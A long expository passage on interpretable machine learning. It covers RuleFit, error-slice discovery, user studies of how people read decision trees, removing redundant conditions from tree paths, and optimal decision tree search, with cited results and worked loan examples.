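PRIM describes regions one at a time. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduced RuleFit, which builds a whole model from regions that may overlap. RuleFit first grows several hundred small trees of different sizes on random parts of the table. Every node except the root becomes a rule, so the four-leaf loan tree would supply six rules, including "high debt" on its own. A typical run of 333 trees gives about 2,000 rules.

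RuleFit then gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules a record satisfies:

F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₖrₖ(x)

Here rₖ(x) is 1 if record x satisfies rule k and 0 otherwise. With two classes, the sign of F gives the prediction. RuleFit chooses the weights aₖ to minimize the prediction loss plus the lasso penalty λΣ|aₖ|, which sets 80% to 90% of the weights to exactly zero. The penalty most strongly discourages rules with very small or very large support, because they need large weights to have much effect overall.

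RuleFit had lower error than both of two methods that combine whole trees on almost all of 100 simulated classification problems with 10,000 records each. On another simulated table, where only eight of 100 features mattered, its six most important terms described the true pattern reasonably well and used none of the irrelevant features, but the full model had 351 terms. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) reports a later version that was sparser and more accurate than the original on four data sets.

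Overlap costs the reader the tree's guarantee that exactly one rule applies. Friedman and Popescu's model of house prices in 506 Boston neighborhoods has 215 terms, among them these four:

| Rule | Weight | Support |
|---|---|---|
| more than 6.62 rooms, nitric oxide below 0.67 | +$2,260 | 23% |
| more than 6.64 rooms, nitric oxide below 0.67 | +$1,300 | 21% |
| more than 7.44 rooms, pupil-teacher ratio below 17.9 | +$2,580 | 4.9% |
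| more than 7.45 rooms, pupil-teacher ratio below 19.7 | +$2,150 | 5.7% |

The top two rules are nearly the same, as are the bottom two. A neighborhood with 7.5 rooms per house, clean air and a pupil-teacher ratio of 17 satisfies all four, which together add $8,290 to the prediction before the other 211 terms are counted. The top rule's $2,260 is the change in the prediction when every other term stays the same, which can hardly happen when another rule covers almost the same places. It is not the price difference between neighborhoods that satisfy the rule and those that don't.

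Friedman and Popescu warn that a rule combining two features doesn't prove that the features interact, because other rules can cancel the effect. They recommend studying the whole equation instead. RuleFit's rules are a useful source of candidate regions, but an analyst who wants to report one as a finding should first count the records it covers in the table.

### Regions where a classifier is wrong

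Analysts can use the same searches to look for a model's mistakes. They run the model on labelled records, mark each prediction as right or wrong in a new column, and grow a tree to predict that column. Unlike a surrogate tree, which describes what the model predicts, this tree describes where the predictions are wrong.

The records should be ones the model did not train on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few mistakes they make on that data reveal little about how they will do on new records.

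Most predictions are usually right, so the predicted class at each leaf is of little use. Suppose the bank's network is wrong on 200 of 1,000 new loans, and a split separates 300 loans with 120 errors from 700 with 80. The error rates are 40% and 11%, but both leaves predict "right". CART's pruning by error count would remove this split, just as it removed the split on job tenure. The analyst should prune by impurity instead and read the error rate at each leaf.

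Chung and colleagues built a program called Slice Finder for this task. A slice is a region defined by a few conditions, such as "country is Germany and gender is male". Slice Finder compares the model's loss (a measure of how bad its predictions are) inside and outside the slice. It divides the difference by the typical spread of the losses to get an effect size, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Among slices with a large enough effect, it ranks those with the fewest conditions first, then the largest.

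It can search in two ways. The tree search grows a CART tree around the misclassified records and checks the slices level by level. The lattice search tries every single condition, then combinations of two, and so on, adding conditions only to slices that have not already qualified. Its slices can overlap. For a random forest that predicted whether people in a census earned more than $50,000, the two searches returned these top five slices:

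| Search | Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | married to a civilian | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Lattice | husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Lattice | wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Lattice | capital gain of 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Lattice | capital gain of 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |
| Tree | married to a civilian | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Tree | four conditions | 7 | 0.58 |
| Tree | five conditions | 855 | 0.43 |
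| Tree | at least five conditions | 5 | 1.07 |
| Tree | six conditions | 101 | 0.47 |

Both searches find married people first. Every later slice from the tree has to begin with "not married to a civilian", so the tree can't return husbands as a group, and its slices come to have more conditions and are mostly small. The lattice slices all have one condition, but some of them overlap heavily. The husbands and wives add up to 13,869 people, who must be nearly the same people as the 14,065 in the top slice.

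Chung and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two searches by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen slices and testing how well each search recovered those slices. The lattice search did better than the tree search on synthetic data, where some of the slices overlapped, and the results on the census data were similar. On a table of 984 card transactions, the tree search ran out of records after seven slices. The tree search was faster, however, when the user wanted fewer than five slices.

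The slices of five and seven people look like ones a search would find by chance. For these lists, Chung and colleagues assumed that every slice was statistically significant, and they evaluated the significance tests separately. Slice Finder's safeguard is α-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses part of it on each test and increases it after each discovery. The number of tests doesn't have to be set in advance, which suits a user who keeps asking for more slices.

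Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, measured how much such safeguards matter. They split each data set into four equal parts, using one each to train an XGBoost model, search for weak regions, test them for significance and evaluate the results. They scored a region by how far the model's AUC there fell below its AUC on the whole table. A plain search took the five regions with the largest drop among those with at least 20 records. Their full method multiplied the drop by the region's size and by a factor that favors balanced classes, and penalized regions that added little to a simpler one.

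| Data set | Plain search: average size | AUC drop | Significant | Full method: average size | AUC drop | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 25 | 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 0.05 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 27 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 0.06 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 22 | 0.83 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 0.16 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 24 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 0.12 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 29 | 0.64 | 0 of 5 | none | none | 0 of 41 |

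Only one of the plain search's 25 regions passed the test. On the Census and Adult data, its regions had about 25 records each, of which on average about one was negative. If the model ranks that one record above all the others, the AUC is zero, so a single mistake can look like a total failure. The full method's regions are much more reliable, but their weaknesses are much milder, partly because its score rewards size so heavily that a drop of 0.05 across 6,753 records counts for more than a drop of 0.95 across 25.

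The full method can still find a small region if the model fails badly enough there. When Siegl and colleagues reversed the model's scores for 54 records in the Adult data, the full method ranked that region at the top and the plain search missed it. But the full method failed to find the region with two other performance measures. Small tables are a harder problem, because the significance test rejected almost everything when there were fewer than about 2,500 records to search.

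Auditors now also use slice searches on language models, with columns that describe each question instead of each borrower. In one example from *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a slice with two conditions had an error rate of 88%, and adding a third condition raised the rate to 95%. The paper treats such slices as candidates that still need confirmation, and it warns that a long conjunction is not separate evidence that each of its conditions explains the errors.

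## What readers can follow and which conditions a rule needs, from 2011

Every condition in a rule takes time to read, and the prediction may not depend on all of them. Since 2011, researchers have tested how well people use trees and rules, and have found ways to identify unnecessary conditions on a path.

People read trees for different purposes. A loan officer with one application follows a single path from the root to a leaf. An auditor checking the whole policy has to read every path. A refused applicant who wants to know what would happen with a higher income has to compare one path with others. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish between a tree's local complexity, which is the number of conditions to check for one record, and its global complexity, for which the most important measure is the number of leaves.

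### Tables, trees and rules

In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues asked business students to use decision tables, trees and if-then rules to classify records, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and judge whether two models were equivalent. The results favored decision tables in which exactly one row applies to each record, as Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) report in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* The students had never used any of the three formats, so Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, question whether the result applies to experienced users.

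Trees have done better than rules in other comparisons. Also in 2011, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson showed students pairs of models, and the students found trees easier to understand than rules. That study collected only opinions, but Bastani and colleagues tested graduate students, who answered more accurately with a tree than with a rule list.

### One path, a changed case and the whole tree

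Piltaver and colleagues studied what makes one tree easier to use than another. They wrote 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish, a subject everyone knew. Of the 69 participants, 52 finished: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists. Four kinds of question had right and wrong answers.

| Task | What people had to do | Correct | Average time |
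|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | find the class of one animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | say which features must change, must stay the same or don't matter for an animal to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that don't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

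People made errors about five times as often on questions about a changed case as on simple classification. The format may account for some of the difference. The "explain" questions needed a click for every level of the path, which gave people more chances to slip and slowed their answers, while the other questions needed only one click.

Experience mattered more as the tasks got harder. Experts classified 99% of animals correctly, and students made about three times as many errors. On changed cases, experts scored 96% and students 83%. On the "discover" questions, experts scored 89% and students 64%. A bank that tests a tree only on its own analysts would probably overestimate how well customers can use it.

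The strongest influence was question depth, Piltaver and colleagues' term for the depth of the deepest leaf someone must reach to answer the question. In 18 comparisons between classification questions that differed by one step in depth, the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 and felt harder in 16, but depth had no effect on accuracy. Adding leaves elsewhere in the tree also slowed people down, but less consistently, and only when the question wasn't trivial.

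For the tree as a whole, the number of leaves mattered most. When people rated 11 trees for difficulty, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with depth. People also compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no preference. Two trees with nine leaves each, one with a depth of two and the other with a depth of four, got an average of 0.15. Other differences produced clearer preferences:

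| Preferred tree | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| drawn as a diagram, with colors and pie charts | written as plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| meaningful feature and class names | meaningless names | 1.54 |
| diagram with colors and pie charts | simpler diagram | 1.1 |
| shallower branches on the left | branches in random order | 0.56 |

Drawing the tree well therefore mattered about as much to these readers as removing six of its ten leaves. They were evenly divided on whether two-way or three-way splits were easier. Piltaver and colleagues also proposed scores that can give more weight to leaves with many records, since a tree is more convenient if most records take short paths. The best of these scores had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings, no better than counting leaves.

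People were also slower and less accurate when they checked a negated statement, and negation had a larger effect than question depth, leaves or branching. Path rules can contain many negations because each "no" on the way to a leaf adds one.

None of the trees had more than 20 nodes, so these results say little about surrogates with hundreds of leaves.

### What people wrongly infer from a tree

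*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* (Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, 2024) used trees to teach people with less training to recognize cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. More rules give learners more knowledge but can overload them. Features of the tree were correlated with how well people understood it, and the researchers trained a model to predict understanding and choose the most suitable tree. In further experiments on Crohn's disease, this approach improved both understanding and classification.

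In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that used measurements such as blood pressure and body mass index to predict whether an anonymous person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. For 99 of them the model was a decision tree, and for the other 101 it was logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features.

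One explanation was the model itself, shown as a tree diagram or a formula. People who saw the tree judged statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", for example that raising a person's blood pressure to 130 and changing nothing else would move that person from low to high risk. Across the tree and the formula, only 50% of answers were correct, compared with 85% for another explanation, a chart of how one person's prediction changed with two of the features. For questions about a changed case, showing the relevant part of the model therefore worked much better than showing all of it.

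Xuan and colleagues also asked questions the explanations could not settle, such as whether blood pressure had the most impact on a particular person's result. People tended to assume that the feature at the root of the tree was the most important. Those who answered such questions about the displayed model incorrectly were more confident, on average, than those who correctly said they could not tell. Across all the explanations, people who saw the tree were also worse at recognizing these limits than people who saw the formula. A feature can be at the root and still have no bearing on someone's result, as the loan example below shows, though some participants may have meant by "most impact" only that the tree tests that feature first.

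*ReShap* (2026) described an experiment in which 50 people looked at scenes from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which move a decision tree would choose. The researchers measured their speed, accuracy and trust in the tree. The experiment tests how well people follow one path, the easiest task for Piltaver's respondents, but not whether people understand the tree's strategy or can predict how its choice would change.

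### Finding the conditions that a prediction needs

Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the applicant has missed a payment, or if the applicant has high debt and a low income. The smallest tree for this policy tests for missed payments first and has three splits. A tree that started with debt or income would need four, because it would test for missed payments in both branches.

| Path rule | Decision | Conditions that are enough |
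|---|---|---|
| missed payment | refuse | missed payment |
| no missed payment, high debt, low income | refuse | high debt, low income |
| no missed payment, high debt, income not low | grant | no missed payment, income not low |
| no missed payment, debt not high | grant | no missed payment, debt not high |

The second path rule is accurate but misleading. It lists "no missed payment" among the conditions for refusal, although a missed payment would also have led to refusal. Someone who assumes the root is the most important feature would pick out this condition, the only one that made no difference to the decision.

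Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give an exact way to remove such conditions. Let P be the conditions on a path and c the class at its leaf. If a path tests one feature several times, those tests count as a single condition, such as an income between 20,000 and 40,000. A set S of conditions from P is a sufficient reason if:

- every possible record that meets all the conditions in S gets class c, whatever its other features are; and
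- no condition can be removed from S without losing this guarantee.

To find a sufficient reason, their algorithm goes through the features on the path one at a time:

1. Drop the condition on that feature, so that it can take any value.
2. Go through the tree from the root. At a split on a feature whose condition is still in place, follow only the branches that agree with the condition. At any other split, follow every branch.
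3. If this reaches a leaf with a different class, put the condition back. Otherwise leave it out.

For the second path rule, the algorithm first drops "no missed payment" and follows both branches at the root. One branch ends immediately in refusal, and the other leads through high debt and low income to refusal, so the algorithm leaves the condition out. When it drops "high debt", it reaches a leaf that grants the loan, so it puts the condition back. The same happens with "low income". The sufficient reason is therefore "high debt and low income".

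One pass is enough because dropping more conditions can only make more leaves reachable, so a condition that was needed at one step will still be needed later. The time for one path is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Izza and colleagues took an average of 70 seconds to train each tree with one program and 0.06 seconds to remove the unnecessary conditions from all its paths.

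A path can have several sufficient reasons, and which one the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it goes through the features. In a large tree for census data, for instance, one path of 14 splits has two sufficient reasons, one with five features and one with six, and no feature can be removed from either. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard in general.

C4.5 also shortens rules, but it drops a condition when the estimated error on new records does not rise, so the shorter rule may disagree with the tree. A sufficient reason always agrees with the tree's prediction, but this guarantee does not extend to the default rate. If 89% of the borrowers at the second leaf defaulted, that figure applies to borrowers with no missed payments. The shortened rule also covers borrowers who missed a payment, and their default rate could be quite different. Anyone who uses the shortened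 rule to describe the data must recalculate the rate from all the records it covers.

The guarantee also covers combinations of features that never occur, which can make a reason longer than necessary. Izza and colleagues show how to add known restrictions, such as that nobody is both retired and under 18, so that the algorithm ignores impossible records.

### How many conditions can be unnecessary

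The number of unnecessary conditions has no fixed limit. Izza and colleagues prove this with a policy that gives a positive answer if at least one of m yes-or-no features is true. For example, a bank might refuse anyone with at least one of 20 warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a "yes" leads to refusal and a "no" leaves 19 signs to test in the same way. Every tree that represents this policy exactly, including the smallest, therefore has a refusal path that lists 19 signs the applicant doesn't have and one the applicant does, although that one would have been enough.

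How much this matters depends on how many people reach the long paths. If each sign were present in half of all applicants, independently of the others, the average refusal path would have only about two conditions. If that share were 2%, the average would be about ten, nine of them unnecessary. Banks presumably look for rare warning signs, so the second case is more realistic.

Izza and colleagues then counted redundant paths, meaning those with at least one unnecessary feature, in four groups of trees.

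| Trees | Share of paths that were redundant |
|---|---|
| learned with Interpretable AI, depth at most six | 32.1% on average |
| learned with ITI, an older greedy program | 46.9% on average |
| 24 examples from textbooks and articles | 11% to 80% |
| 4 trees from programs for optimal sparse trees | 55% to 75% |

The learned trees came from 67 public data sets. The share of redundant paths ranged from 0% for handwritten digits to 86% for a data set on cars, both with Interpretable AI. The textbook examples include the first figure in the book that introduced CART, where two of the four paths are redundant. The 24 textbook trees are not a random sample, but each has at least one redundant path.

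There are few optimal trees, but they show that a tree optimized for few errors and few leaves can still have unnecessary conditions, as in the loan policy. In one optimal tree for tic-tac-toe positions, a path tests five squares. It requires an X in the top right and bottom right corners and no X in three other squares, but the two X's alone are enough for the prediction.

Most of the redundant paths in the smaller trees were only slightly too long. In the 27 Interpretable AI trees for which the paper lists redundancy, on average about a quarter of the features on redundant paths were unnecessary. That is usually one or two conditions, because these trees had a depth of at most six. Redundancy was much worse in deep trees. In an ITI tree for thyroid disease, one path had 40 splits, but its sufficient reasons had five or six features. Some of that gap may come from repeated tests of the same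 feature, which are common in ITI's trees.

### Whether unnecessary conditions make trees hard to interpret

Izza and colleagues conclude that, if being interpretable means giving succinct explanations, decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable". They are right that people should not treat a path as a minimal reason. They point out that in medicine, an unnecessary condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. But their broader conclusion is too strong, even if we accept their premise.

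The reported averages make redundant paths look like a smaller problem than the counts of paths suggest. Redundant paths covered an average of 20.1% of the possible combinations of feature values in the Interpretable AI trees and 37.7% in the ITI trees. So in an average tree of either kind, most combinations lead to a path with no conditions to remove. In some trees, though, redundant paths covered up to 89% or 98% of the combinations. Real records are not spread evenly over all possible combinations, so the share of people affected could be higher or lower.

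The premise is also doubtful. Izza and colleagues measured trees and did not test readers. In Piltaver's experiment, people took longer to classify animals when the paths were longer, but they were no less accurate. This suggests one or two unnecessary conditions slow a reader by a few seconds, though it doesn't show whether people also misunderstand the reasons for a decision.

A condition that is unnecessary for one purpose may be useful for another. "No missed payment" keeps the two refusal rules from overlapping. Without it, an applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a low income satisfies both rules. C4.5's shortened rules have the same drawback. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree can avoid redundancy entirely only if its classes can be described by rules that do not overlap and have no unnecessary conditions. Few policies are likely to have this form.

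The condition also helps when a reader asks about a changed case. Suppose an applicant with high debt, a low income and no missed payments asks whether a higher income would help. From the sufficient reason, the applicant learns only that the bank will refuse as long as debt stays high and income low. To learn that a higher income would lead to approval, the applicant also needs to know that no missed payment is on record. For this kind of question, Izza and colleagues define a contrastive explanation, a smallest set of features that would have to change for the prediction to change. This applicant has two, debt alone and income alone. An algorithm can list them all quickly because each comes from a path that ends in a different class.

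These calculations are fast because the classifier is a tree. For several other kinds of model, finding even one sufficient reason is computationally hard. Izza and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that trees can justifiably be called interpretable because rigorous explanations for them are easy to compute. A sensible practice would be to show an applicant the sufficient reason for a decision and the changes that would reverse the decision, and to keep the full tree for people who need to check the policy.

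### Growing trees that use fewer features per rule

Souza and colleagues try to shorten rules as the tree grows. They define the explanation size of a leaf as the number of different features tested on its path. A path that tests debt three times and income once has a depth of four but an explanation size of two, because its rule needs only a range for debt and a limit for income. A tree's average explanation size weights each leaf by its share of the records.

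Explanation size can differ from the number of conditions in a sufficient reason. The path for high debt and low income has an explanation size of three, but its sufficient reason has two conditions. When every feature is a yes-or-no question, testing one twice on the same path is redundant, so explanation size equals depth. Explanation size is therefore useful mainly for tables with numerical columns.

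A tree that keeps reusing a few features need not become very deep. Souza and colleagues prove a limit on the depth for trees that classify every record in the table correctly. If the table has n records and the shallowest such tree has depth D, then some such tree has the smallest possible explanation size and a depth of at most 2D + log₂ n. For 1,000 records and a D of 6, that is at most 21.

The proof starts with a tree that gives every value of a feature its own branch. Such a tree never needs to test a feature twice on one path, so its depth equals its explanation size. The proof then replaces each many-way split with a series of two-way splits on the same feature, arranged so that the branches with the most records come first. Reaching a branch with a share s of the node's records takes at most log₂(1/s) + 2 splits. Along a whole path, the logarithms add up to at most log₂ n, and the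 2s add up to twice the depth of the original tree.

For some tables, no tree minimizes both depth and explanation size. There are tables with n records and c classes for which every tree has either a depth of more than α/2 times the minimum or an explanation size of more than log₂(n/c)/(4α) times the minimum, for any α within a certain range. Allowing a deeper tree weakens the lower bound on explanation size. The conflict looks mild for tables of ordinary size. With a million records, two classes and α = 4, a tree limited to twice the minimum depth would need an explanation size at least about 1.2 times the minimum.

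The construction in the proof is too wasteful for practical use, so Souza and colleagues designed a faster algorithm, SER-DT. It measures the work left at a node as the number of pairs of records with different classes, multiplied by the total weight of the records there. It looks for splits that leave at most half of this work in either child. Among those, it picks the one with the lowest weighted Gini impurity, after multiplying the impurity by 0.97 if the path has already tested that feature. For example, suppose a path has tested debt but not income, and the best splits on income and debt give impurities of 0.300 and 0.305. The discount lowers the second to 0.296, so the algorithm tests debt again. If no split halves the work, SER-DT uses two splits on one feature to isolate the value that accounts for most of it.

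The resulting tree's depth and explanation size are each within a factor proportional to log n of the best possible. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor.

Souza and colleagues compared SER-DT with CART on 20 data sets. They limited both to a depth of six and averaged the results over ten random divisions of the records into training and test sets.

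| Data set | SER-DT accuracy | CART accuracy | SER-DT average explanation size | CART average explanation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 82.0% | 81.9% | 1.45 | 4.29 |
| Sensorless drive diagnosis | 87.4% | 80.1% | 2.94 | 4.03 |
| Banknotes | 97.6% | 98.1% | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Poker hands | 52.9% | 55.0% | 1.80 | 4.30 |
| Letter recognition | 44.9% | 47.9% | 3.34 | 5.50 |
| Average of all 20 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 2.93 | 3.97 |

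On average, SER-DT's rules used about one feature fewer than CART's at almost the same accuracy. On the credit card data, CART's rules used about three times as many features without predicting defaults any better. The accuracies differed by more than one percentage point on seven data sets, and CART was more accurate on four of them. The longest rules differed less in length, averaging 5.19 features for CART and 4.69 for SER-DT.

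The comparison slightly favors SER-DT, because Souza and colleagues chose the 0.97 discount after seeing how different values affected test accuracy on the same 20 data sets. They also did not test the trees on people. Piltaver's results on depth give some reason to expect a benefit, since SER-DT's trees also had a lower average depth than CART's. But someone following a path still has to check every split, including repeated splits on the same feature, unless the software first combines those into a single range.

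## Finding the most accurate small tree, from 2017

SER-DT, like CART, grows a tree from the root down and never revises a split. The alternative is to search over whole trees and keep the best one. Programs written in the 1970s did this, but only for small problems. Since 2017, better algorithms and faster computers have made such a search practical for many ordinary tables. The search produces an optimal tree, with a proof that no other tree within the size limit has a better score.

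### The price of a leaf

Most of these programs look for the tree with the lowest value of

errors + λ × n × leaves

where n is the number of records and λ is the price of a leaf as a share of the table. This is CART's pruning formula, with λ in place of α and a count of errors in place of the error rate. At λ = 0.01, the loan tree with splits on debt and income costs 190, which is 160 errors plus ten for each of its three leaves. Adding the split on job tenure raises the cost to 200.

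CART compares only the trees it can get by cutting branches off one large greedy tree. If that tree starts with a bad split, so does every pruned version with more than one leaf. An optimal search compares all trees up to a depth limit, so it can find the four-leaf tree for exclusive-or even when the data has many irrelevant features.

The penalty per leaf also sets a minimum size for leaves. If a leaf classifies only eight loans correctly, removing the split above it and sending its loans down the other branch would add at most eight errors and remove a leaf whose penalty equals ten errors. The best tree therefore has no such leaf. In general, each leaf of an optimal tree with at least one split must classify at least λn records correctly.

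The same λ penalizes each leaf by more errors in a larger table. At λ = 0.02, the penalty per leaf equals 20 errors with 1,000 loans and about 770 errors with 38,474 records. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) state the penalty as a whole number of errors, which is easier to interpret. A λ that looks small can also be too large. Some researchers set λ to 1/16 to get trees with at most 16 leaves. But van der Linden and colleagues point out that a perfect tree with 16 leaves would then be penalized as much as getting every record wrong, so with two classes a single leaf would always score better.

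### From integer programs to independent subtrees

In 2017, Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn wrote the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) describes how it works. Yes-or-no variables represent which feature each split uses, which leaf each record falls into, and which class each leaf predicts. The constraints ensure that every record falls into a leaf that fits its values. A general-purpose solver then looks for the settings with the fewest errors.

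This approach can use any threshold on a numerical feature, and requirements such as a limit on leaf size are easy to add. But it is slow. With 10,000 records and 16 leaves, it needs 160,000 variables just to assign records to leaves. To rule out bad trees, the solver first lets the variables take fractional values, so that a record can be partly in one leaf and partly in another. This gives a lower bound on the number of errors, but the bound is usually weak. The solver also doesn't use the fact that the two sides of a split can be solved separately. Van der Linden and colleagues note that most of Bertsimas and Dunn's tests used only 100 records or trees of depth two, and that on larger problems their program did not reach a proven optimum.

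Later programs use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. Once a tree has split on debt, the best subtree for high-debt loans does not depend on what happens to the other loans. The lowest cost for a group of records is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

- the cost of making the group a leaf, which is λn plus its errors;
- the lowest total, over all possible splits, of the best costs for the two resulting groups, each with one less level of depth.

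Different paths often lead to the same group. Splitting on debt and then income produces the same group of high-debt, low-income loans as splitting on income and then debt. The program stores its answer for each group and reuses it. This saves a lot of work deeper in the tree, where four conditions can occur in 24 orders.

Bounds save even more work, as *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) explains. A tree's score is its number of errors plus ten for each leaf, and lower is better. Any subtree with a split has at least two leaves, so it scores at least 20. If a group would make ten errors or fewer as a leaf, it would score 20 or less, so splitting it can't lower the score and the program doesn't try. The same reasoning can rule out a split near the root. Suppose the program has already found the loan tree, which scores 190, and then tries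 splitting on the borrower's region first. The best subtree for one side scores 175. The other side would make more than ten errors as a leaf, so it scores at least 20 whether or not it is split. The total is at least 195, so the program can reject the split on region without searching the second side.

In 2022, Emir Demirović and colleagues introduced a shortcut for the last two levels of the tree, which is described in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025). The program counts how often each pair of features occurs together in each class and gets the other numbers by subtraction, so it doesn't have to divide the records again for each possible tree. Of the 300 loans that defaulted, 200 had high debt and 160 had both high debt and low income, so 40 had high debt and a higher income. Of the 700 repaid loans, 100 had high debt and 20 had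 both high debt and low income, so 80 had high debt and a higher income. Predicting the more common outcome in each high-debt leaf therefore gives 20 errors for low income and 40 for higher income. With 20 features, there are only 190 pairs to count, and the counts give the errors of every possible tree of depth two.

Most of these programs accept only yes-or-no features, so the user must first replace each numerical column with questions such as "is income at most 20,000?" Van der Linden and colleagues use thresholds that divide each column into about ten equal groups. If the best income threshold falls halfway between two of these, using either one puts about 5% of the records on the wrong side. The tree is optimal only among trees that use the chosen thresholds.

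Adding thresholds reduces this problem but lengthens the search. In the worst case, the number of groups to examine is proportional to (2k)^d for k yes-or-no features and depth d. Turning 20 features into 200 can therefore multiply the work at depth four by 10,000. STreeD, a program by van der Linden and colleagues, could find optimal trees of depth four within two hours for up to about 250 yes-or-no features and 100,000 records, or 150 features and a million records. Other programs take their thresholds from an ensemble of trees or search numerical columns directly.

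### How much accuracy the search adds

Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. Some compared small optimal trees with greedy trees of any size, and others did not tune both methods properly. Van der Linden and colleagues compared the two methods on 180 data sets with two classes. They gave both methods the same yes-or-no features, chose the size of each tree by cross-validation, and measured accuracy on new records.

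| Depth limit for both methods | Data sets | Average advantage over CART |
|---|---|---|
| Three | all | 1.3 percentage points |
| Four | all | 1.0 points |
| Four | 250 records or fewer | 0.2 points (standard error 0.4) |
| Four | more than 250 records | 1.6 points (standard error 0.2) |

On small data sets, the advantage of optimal trees is too small to distinguish from zero. A search over all trees finds the best fit to the training records, but with so few records that fit is partly due to chance. Without tuning, optimal trees overfit small samples more than greedy trees of the same depth, but tuning removed this difference. Tuning the depth, the number of leaves or λ gave similar results, although tuning the depth produced slightly larger trees.

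Without a depth limit, CART was slightly but not significantly more accurate than optimal trees of depth four, and it needed much larger trees. On the Electricity data with 10,000 training records, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with over 100. With more records, unrestricted CART kept improving, and on the largest data sets its trees grew to tens of thousands of nodes. Optimal trees are therefore useful mainly to people who need to read the rules. Someone who only wants accurate predictions would usually do better with an ensemble than with either kind of tree.

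Van der Linden and colleagues also generated data from random trees of depth three, so they knew the true splits. With more than 1,000 records, both methods predicted new records perfectly, but CART used an average of 11 leaves when eight were enough. When they limited CART's depth to four, its accuracy leveled off at 98%. Adding records made its choice of early splits more consistent but no better. Both methods found about the same share of the true splits, but CART added more false ones, especially as the number of features grew. Anyone who read such a tree as a description of the data would mistake the false splits for real patterns.

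The comparison covers only data sets that suit optimal search. To keep the running time manageable, van der Linden and colleagues included only those with at most 50 features, of which no more than eight were numerical. The advantage of about one point is also an average, and Babbar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the gap was as large as ten points on some data sets.

### Why purity is the wrong final objective

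Greedy algorithms do better with Gini or entropy than with error counts, but an optimal search that minimizes impurity can select a tree that makes more mistakes. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that entropy is lower for two leaves of four records each, one with two errors and the other with none, than for one leaf of eight records with a single error.

A greedy algorithm never faces this choice, because splitting a leaf can't raise its number of errors. A search over whole trees does face it, because different trees group the records differently. For example, suppose seven of 12 loans were repaid and five defaulted, and two trees divide them as follows:

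| Tree | Leaves (repaid, defaulted) | Errors | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (7, 1) and (0, 4) | 1 | 4.35 bits |
| Second | (2, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 3) | 2 | 4.00 bits |

The second tree has more leaves and more errors, and one of its rules is right only half the time. Its entropy is still lower, because the other two leaves are pure and the first error in a leaf raises entropy the most.

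Greedy growth needs a curved measure because it scores each split without considering the splits that will follow. An optimal search scores the first split by the best complete tree that starts with it, so it can accept a split that brings no improvement on its own.

The experiments on the 180 data sets support this explanation, since optimal trees were more accurate on new records when the search counted errors. For small samples with noisy features, using C4.5's pessimistic error estimate instead of a plain error count improved accuracy by about one percentage point, probably because the estimate discourages small leaves.

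Counting errors has the same drawback here as in CART's pruning. With any positive penalty per leaf, an optimal tree never has two sibling leaves that predict the same class, so it would leave out the split on job tenure. A bank that wants to know the default rate in each group would not see how the rate differs by job tenure.

### Making the weakest rule better

Counting errors over the whole tree can conceal an inaccurate rule among accurate ones. The average accuracy doesn't help someone who reads only the rule that applies to them. Nemecek and colleagues therefore propose judging a tree by its leaf accuracy, the accuracy in its worst leaf. On the training records, this is the purity of the least pure leaf.

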